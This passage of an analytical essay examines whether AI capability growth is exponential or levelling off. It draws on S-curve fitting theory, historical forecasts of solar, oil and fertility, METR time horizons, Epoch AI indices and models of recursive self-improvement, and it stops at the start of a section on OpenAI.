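Doubling K adds ln(2)/r, or one doubling time, to t₀. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every data point, assume ceilings that differ by a factor of a thousand, and still place the inflection point only ten doublings apart. With a doubling time of seven months, that is just under six years. Early data leave the ceiling uncertain by orders of magnitude, so they can't support a confident prediction of a plateau. But even if AI has a thousand times more room to grow than sceptics think, near-exponential growth would last only about six years longer.

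### When the curve isn't exactly logistic

In principle, three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that this is little help because it works only if growth slows exactly as the logistic equation assumes, gradually and from the very beginning. For example, a curve might grow at a constant rate until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then start to slow. Below that halfway point, such curves are identical for every higher ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart.

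Real technologies might behave like this. The first people to adopt a product are often enthusiasts, and if they differ enough from everyone else, their behaviour can't be used to predict when the majority will stop buying. A logistic curve fitted to the early data still gives a ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the choice of equation.

Sandberg and colleagues also found that the errors are systematic. They simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases came in. Until the true inflection point arrived, the fitted one stayed close to the day of the forecast. Anyone who fits an S-curve to growing data should therefore expect the fitted inflection point to fall near the present. This is a reason to give less weight to the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which put the inflection point shortly before they made the fit, though it doesn't prove them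 wrong.

Even a visible bend doesn't show which curve applies. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into a strict lockdown. The curve was visibly bending and the model matched the past data well, yet it gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak. In the other 74% of fits, the epidemic was moving from a fast exponential to a slower one. When they repeated the fit on artificial data without any errors, the range of possible futures was still wide.

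Spain's cases did peak, around 18 April. But on 30 March, the day after the data ended, the government closed all non-essential businesses. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have made an important difference, and no analysis of the earlier curve could have included it.

The compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues model would bend AI's curve into a slower exponential rather than toward a ceiling. On a chart, that bend could for years look like the start of a plateau.

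### How much of the curve a forecaster must see

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tested how well fitting recovers an S-curve's true values. They generated artificial S-curves, added random noise, and ran about 35,000 fits. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

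Half of the curve means the data up to the inflection point, when the quantity has less than one doubling left. A forecaster can therefore estimate the ceiling to within 20% only once little growth is left to forecast. Estimates from less of the curve are much worse. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, return to the simulations in which the data covered only the first 20% of the curve. Among those fits, one with a 10% lower growth rate could have a ceiling twice as high. They call this the fundamental weakness of the method, and add that a prediction becomes less interesting as it becomes more accurate.

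These figures are also best-case because the artificial data came from logistic curves. The simulations therefore include error from noise but not error from choosing the wrong equation.

Modis is an enthusiast for S-curves, which makes his warnings about them more persuasive. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he writes that whatever program one uses, the fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low as it is allowed". To compensate, he usually fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the curve with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics, fairly, that this was within the expected error, but the forecast was wrong in the direction he had warned about.

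### Tests on real technologies

To find out how often real trends bend, which simulations can't show, researchers use hindcasting. They make forecasts as of past dates and check them against what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas from earlier research, using cost data for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

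| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright, lagged | cumulative production a year earlier | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | nearly as good, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | annual production | worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | cumulative and annual production | worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | fitted the past well, forecast badly |

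Wright's law and Moore's law did almost equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case, so the data could barely distinguish between them. Nordhaus's formula failed because its extra flexibility let it fit chance variation in the past data, a problem called overfitting. A logistic curve carries a similar risk, since it adds a ceiling to the exponential and early data provide almost no evidence of where that ceiling is.

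Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues, using data ending in 2009, expected their forecasts for household solar electricity to be off by about a factor of two in 2020 and a factor of five in 2030.

None of the six formulas levels off over time by itself, so the study didn't test exponentials against S-curves. Sood and colleagues did run that test on performance, and neither curve beat a forecast of no change. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes another comparison, in which a Lotka–Volterra model was the most accurate, ahead of logistic curves and Moore's law. Biologists use Lotka–Volterra models for species that compete or prey on one another.

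Farmer and Lafond also used hindcasting to test their random-walk model. They made over 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. For forecasts based on so few years, their formula implies that the typical error in the logarithm of cost is about three times as large after five years as after one, five times as large after ten and nine times as large after twenty. Actual errors grew roughly as predicted, but they were larger at every horizon than independent yearly shocks would produce, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another.

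Even a long trend leaves the future uncertain. Solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year for 33 years, but Farmer and Lafond still estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond found that, at long range, technologies improved slightly more slowly than the forecasts implied, as one would expect if some trends gradually flatten. The bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, but there was some evidence of it beyond that, from fewer data. The test probably understates the effect, because they had first dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the start of a trend can't know which technologies to leave out. Even so, a slight bias after more than a decade is much milder than the sharp levelling-off that critics of AI forecasts often draw.

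### Plateaus called too early

Official forecasters have sometimes predicted a plateau year after year while growth continued. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart of successive official forecasts of solar power. In each forecast, annual additions of solar capacity levelled off at about their latest value, but actual additions kept growing. Farmer and Lafond cite the International Energy Agency's *high*-renewables scenario, in which solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity by 2050, a figure the agency had recently raised from 11%. Solar power supplied about 7% in 2024, after nearly doubling its share in three years. At half that pace, it would pass 16% in the early 2030s.

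Cost forecasts had the same fault. The review of forecasting methods describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, made using expert judgement and formulas such as Wright's law. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates. For country after country with falling birth rates, it projected that the decline would soon slow, but the decline continued at the same pace. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 births per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) had stated that "we do not know how low fertility will fall". The rate can't fall below zero, but that limit doesn't help predict whether it will stop at 1.5 or 0.7.

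Even a sound reason to expect a limit may not be enough to predict when growth will stop, as happened with oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970, though shale drilling took it past the old record in 2018. World output kept rising, and Sandberg and colleagues chart decades of later forecasts of an imminent peak that also failed. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, but how much is worth extracting depends on prices and drilling methods, which kept changing.

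They also cite a paper published in July 2020 that used S-curves to predict that COVID-19 would end with 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

### Exponentials extended too far

Farmer and Lafond answered the energy agency's scenario with an extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and total energy use by 2.6% a year since 1965. If both trends continued, solar would provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They said this was only an extrapolation, and it has turned out far too high. By their figures, electricity takes about 40% of the world's primary energy, so solar's 7% share of electricity in 2024 was about 3% of total energy. Reaching 20% by 2027 would have required a sevenfold rise in three years.

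Solar therefore ended up far above the official scenario and far below the exponential. As in Spain's 74% case, growth had slowed but solar had not levelled off. It was still growing by about 26% a year, which is a doubling every three years.

Forecasts for nuclear power were further off. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Farmer and Lafond remark that someone extrapolating output alone in 1980 would still have been far too optimistic. Costs help to explain why, since American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

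Computer chips are a third case. In the early 2000s Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected processors to run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. Desktop processors were still below 4 gigahertz that year, because faster switching produced more heat than engineers could remove. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that an exponential fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 gave a forecast range that contained every observation for the next four years. Processor speed and transistor count had risen together for decades, and their earlier curves did not show which one would soon stop rising.

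### What makes a predicted ceiling credible

Engineers had a way to tell those two trends apart. Gelsinger had warned that, if chip design continued on its current path, chips would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Anyone could calculate this from measurements of power and area before clock speeds flattened. Similarly, the speed of sound was known long before the blade tips of propeller aircraft approached it.

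For market shares, the ceiling K is 100% by definition, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the parameter that early data determine worst. An epidemic is similar when doctors know how many people can catch the disease, though lockdowns and new variants can still change its course.

Modis trusts an S-curve only when something multiplies and there is competition for a limited resource. Oil met the second condition and the forecasts still failed, so his test needs to be stricter. The forecaster needs an estimate of the limit that doesn't come from the growth curve, and a reason to think that people can't change that limit. The oil forecasters had no such reason, and the UN had neither the estimate nor the reason for birth rates.

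The same standard applies to people who expect an exponential to continue. They need a reason to think that whatever drives the growth will last. In the case of nuclear power, rising costs were a sign that it wouldn't. Without such a reason, they can only use rules of thumb such as Alexander's t/(t + s).

Nobody has an estimate of a ceiling on AI capability that doesn't depend on the curve itself. Limits on the inputs, which include spending, chip production and power supply, are easier to check because people can study them separately. Those limits give a credible reason to expect slower growth if investment stops rising so quickly, but they don't show at what level of capability, if any, progress would stop.

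## What measurements of AI capability show

There is no independent estimate of a ceiling on AI capability, so anyone checking whether progress is slowing has to look for a bend in the measurements. Most people look at METR's time horizons because they go back to 2019 and, unlike test scores, have no built-in maximum.

### A shorter doubling time

Kwa and colleagues published their seven-month doubling time in March 2025. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the record-setting models accounted for 98% of the variation. An exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola. When they tried an S-curve, its inflection point fell far in the future. They predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

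Horizons have since grown faster than that. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gave a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update.

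| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× | ryan_greenblatt |
| Nine months from March 2025 | 3.5 months | 11× | METR |
| Trend as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× | Faisal |

The shorter periods contain only a handful of models, so the difference between two neighbouring rows doesn't mean much. But the doubling time has roughly halved since the original trend, and seems to have held steady after that. Exponential growth that sped up once would produce this pattern. If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time for late 2026 should be clearly shorter than the one for 2025.

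### An S-curve through the same horizons

Ge and colleagues used METR's results up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and kept the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art. They fitted the curve

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

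They also offered an explanation of why progress might be levelling off without anyone noticing. In their second model,

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

where b is the ability of the underlying language model and r is what it gains from training to reason, which counts only for reasoning models. When b and r both follow S-curves, the fit has base ability passing its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, and reasoning passing its own in June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data were bringing smaller gains by 2024, and reasoning arrived in time to hide the slowdown. Progress would then plateau unless another breakthrough of the same size came along. Kurzweil's chain of technologies has much the same structure, but he expects the next link to arrive and Ge and colleagues leave that question open.

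They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimates.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

Much of the gap between the S-curve's error of 27 and the exponential's 340 may come from how Ge and colleagues scored the curves. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself and then scored both curves on that scale, where errors on the longest horizons dominate. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 137. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add 16 to the total squared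 error, while a curve that missed GPT-5 by just 10% would add 188. The S-curve could therefore get the lower error by following the last few models closely, even if it fitted the first five years badly. A fairer comparison would have used an exponential fitted on the same scale, which Ge and colleagues didn't report.

They also scored each curve on the same 15 models they had fitted it to. The S-curve could fit chance variation more closely because it has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two.

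Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves minimise different errors, and they note that their models have more parameters. They also say that data alone can't rule out either hypothesis and that continued exponential growth is plausible. But they still state in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, even in the short term, which is a stronger claim than these fits can support.

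### What the next models did

The published numbers put an upper limit on the ceiling of their single S-curve. The curve's mean squared error was 27 over 15 models, so it missed no model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve was at no more than 2 hours 37 minutes at that point. It had already passed its inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling, so the ceiling must be below 5 hours 15 minutes.

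Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the confidence interval Cotra reported for it was above the S-curve's ceiling. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. But Faisal reports that by November recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is roughly eight times the ceiling. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could account for only a factor of 2.3.

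The two-part model did a little better, staying close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levelling off. Extending that exponential from GPT-5 gives a horizon of around seven hours in July, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already higher than that in February. Horizons have grown faster than predicted by either the S-curves or the exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising.

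The two-part model is hard to test because Ge and colleagues allow for new breakthroughs, so a defender could reply that one must have arrived in 2026. Unless somebody says in advance what would count as a breakthrough, any continued growth can be treated as evidence of one.

### Eight curves tested on later data

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early models and score them on later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) does this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and a measure built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

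For the METR series, the researchers fitted each curve to the results of models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the results of later models. They then added the next model to the data and repeated this until no models were left to add. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

Of the eight candidates, one was a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, which means the horizon in hours grows exponentially. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed one bend, placed wherever it best fit the data. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola.

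On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the test couldn't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. These conclusions held under four different ways of choosing which models to include and how to handle the gaps between releases.

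WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. It may also be because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a change reliably.

None of the eight curves levels off, so Epoch AI did not test an S-curve directly. But if progress had been slowing, the two-line and bent-line candidates could have captured it with a shallower second line. The acceleration is also a problem for a single logistic curve in hours, because its percentage growth rate falls from the start. The growth rate of a product of several logistic curves also falls, because it is the sum of their individual growth rates. The two-part model of Ge and colleagues can still accelerate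 for a while because it treats reasoning as an extra on top of base ability, and growth can speed up as that extra increases.

The winning candidate benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in January 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because nobody had released one. The test is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that anyone could have predicted the speedup.

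### The index since April

Epoch AI's index has kept rising since that test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6 Astra now at 169. (GPT-6 Astra's score probably moved because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can shift old ones.)

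GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, so the record rose by 24 points in the 15 months after its release, or about 19 points a year. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. Two models picked from a noisy series aren't enough to establish a new trend, but they show no sign of flattening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR report which found that Anthropic's progress on the index had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

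The index also provides a rough check on METR's figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, a score of 166 implies a horizon of 21 hours, and a score of 169 implies 32 hours. METR's figure is somewhat higher, but the conversion rate dates from the launch of the index, when horizons were far shorter, so closer agreement would have been surprising.

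### How far to trust the hours

In METR's note on limitations, a main author of its original paper wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. The shortage of long tasks is one reason for caution. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. A model that happened to be good at a few of those tasks could move up the chart without being better at software in general.

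The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged set, METR couldn't get a valid timing and used an expert's figure instead. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) explains that until March 2026 its fitting program mistakenly used a penalised regression instead of finding the values that made the results most likely.

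An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, which is why most of these checks haven't changed the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the doubling time, but it can't be tested with the published data. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. Stronger people finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow.

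Nguyen and Fithian raise a different doubt, because they found that task difficulty does not increase evenly with the time humans take. Both of their statistical models predicted results on unseen tasks better than the usual method on all 12 of their scores. Their time horizon estimates differ most from METR's for AI models of the GPT-4 era. METR had put those horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range in which difficulty increases little with human time. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

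Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's published horizons, a closer match than their own corrected horizons achieved. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with slightly misleading labels in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth.

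The relation between a task's length and its difficulty may not continue beyond the range studied, which ended at about 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise quickly without much gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons will stall while ability keeps improving. Either outcome would change METR's trend for reasons that have little to do with a ceiling on AI ability.

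In other fields, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found this, an earlier METR study of video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and finds it useful for ranking models, but warns that the time horizons depend on which people supply the human times and which puzzles are included.

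The same data can give very different doubling times depending on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The rates differ because people, like AIs, fail more often as tasks get longer, so the paper's horizon is the point where two falling success curves cross. If human success falls 72% as steeply as AI success, a steady 6.8-month doubling in METR's horizon makes the task length at the crossing point double every 1.9 months. A small error in either slope would change this result a lot, so the 1.9-month figure is much less certain than METR's.

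### Work inside the companies

All of these horizons come from tasks that a program can score, and developers can use the same kind of scoring to train their models. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks where success is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

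Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google had published for their internal work, using the same model in each comparison. The horizons were 33 times as long as the published task lengths for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid progress, was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

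His largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, use an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. They imply that, at 80% success, OpenAI's models could do internal tasks of about 12 minutes and Google's could do tasks of about 9 minutes. But that best model was stronger than the ones that produced the companies' results, which inflates the ratios by a factor of about four. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore a better measure of how much benchmarks overstate a model's ability.

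Naam's critics replied that the ECI might be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks might be impossible. Converting ECI scores into hours adds error, but for GPT-6 Astra the conversion gave a shorter horizon than METR reported. Anthropic's lead also looks too small to support the second objection. On Epoch AI's software engineering index, Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which the usual conversion translates into a time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

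Impossible tasks could matter much more. An employee may ask for something that the available data can't answer, or that needs access the AI doesn't have. If 20% of requests are like this, no model can reach 80% success at any length. A smaller share still does a lot of damage. METR gives the horizon at a success rate p as

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon. With β at 1, roughly the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. The table shows what happens to it when some tasks are impossible.

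| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon, relative to no impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 1/2 |
| 15% | 94% | 1/4 |
| 19% | 99% | 1/20 |

Impossible tasks would explain the whole 33-fold gap only if they made up just over 19% of OpenAI's internal tasks. That would be quite a coincidence, though a smaller share could explain part of the gap. Comparing the horizons at 50% success would help settle this, because even if 19% of the tasks were impossible, that horizon would shrink by less than half.

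Some of the gap is surely real. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that the length of checkable software tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, and faster since 2024. But a week-long horizon doesn't mean that a company can give an AI a week of a researcher's work and usually get it back finished.

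Naam also claims that ability at real work is growing more slowly, which is harder to judge. He compares OpenAI's internal horizon in June and October and finds far less growth than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow only 2.2-fold in four months, so his claim depends on roughly one missing doubling. The share of impossible tasks could explain this only if it rose, because a constant share lowers the horizon by the same factor in both months. A rise from 15% to 17.5% would halve the horizon, cancelling almost all of the expected growth. Employees who have come to trust a model may well give it vaguer and more ambitious work, which could raise the share.

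METR's November update provides a longer but less exact comparison. In one of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff to grade, and in another they scored philosophical arguments. The systems did worse than people on the arguments, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those two grades show progress but are too few to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

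## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, possibly because AI systems now help build their successors. If the extra speed came from developers spending more on computing power, progress will slow when their spending slows. If it came from AI doing research, better AI could do more research, and the curve could keep getting steeper. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

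### When AI supplies the labour

Ord starts from Charles Jones's research equation, with research labour in place of population:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is how efficiently software turns computing power into useful work. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

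Now suppose AI does all the research. The labour available is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

where k equals δC^λ and stays constant if C does. Growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. In words, better software has to add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

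The table uses a λ of 0.6 and three values of β. The values are illustrative, not estimated. In each case the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | β = 0.8, r = 0.8 | β = 0.6, r = 1 | β = 0.4, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | after 7.7 years |

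A loop with r below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal if computing power keeps growing. Suppose C grows at a steady rate g. If gains in A added nothing to research labour, A would eventually grow at a rate of λg/β, or 0.75g for the first column. With the feedback, it eventually grows at λg/(β − λ), or 3g. This is four times as fast but still exponential, so a lab that doubles its pace hasn't shown that r is above 1.

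The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In a simple calculation, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. If labour carries only half of λ, and the supply of computing power for experiments is fixed, r in the last column falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Growth that would have reached infinity within eight years slows down instead. (Better algorithms may also make experiments cheaper, which would win some of that back.)

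However, A measures only efficiency. Ord notes that AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's counterexample to hyperbolic growth is dA/dt = A log A. Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another.

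Suppose A starts at 2 and takes a year to double. The second doubling takes seven months and the third takes five. Ten doublings take three and a half years, which is faster than in the r = 1.2 case. But although each doubling is shorter than the last, the total time grows without limit. A thousand doublings take about ten years, and a million take about twenty.

Ord then drops the assumption that growth is continuous. Someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one, so capability rises in steps. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If it stays fixed, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large the steps become. To reach infinity in a finite period, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many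 generations to fit into that period. The gain per generation doesn't have to rise, and can even fall slowly.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. In it, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. If the times keep halving, they add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed at the four-year mark is only 32 times its starting level. It then doubles every three months, which is exponential growth.

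Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better training takes months and a new method of making chips can take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the slow ones don't keep up. He finds it plausible that progress will be exponential at human speed, then superexponential while AI shortens the generation time, then exponential again at machine speed, and will finally level off, making the whole curve look like an S.

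The plateau could still be very high. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the training data, and the human brain sets none of them. A better kind of chip or algorithm might raise some of these ceilings, so an explosion could end far below the limits of intelligence and still far above today's systems. It could also stall early because of flaws in the AI that started it, and the equations can't predict which will happen. Ord also thinks the danger doesn't depend on an explosion, since a steady tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

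### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

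Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Since a steady rise in ECI points corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, this would mean the exponential growth rate of time horizons had nearly doubled.

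The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger. Most of the METR team settled on an estimate that the pace had doubled for well-specified tasks, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

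METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The interviews gave mixed evidence about AI's role. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

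Readers can't check that 80% because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it could not show the redacted material. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the shape of the curve, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

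The redactions justify wide uncertainty about the result, but it is still worth considering because METR chose its own methods and its estimate was close to Anthropic's private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

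### Inside OpenAI

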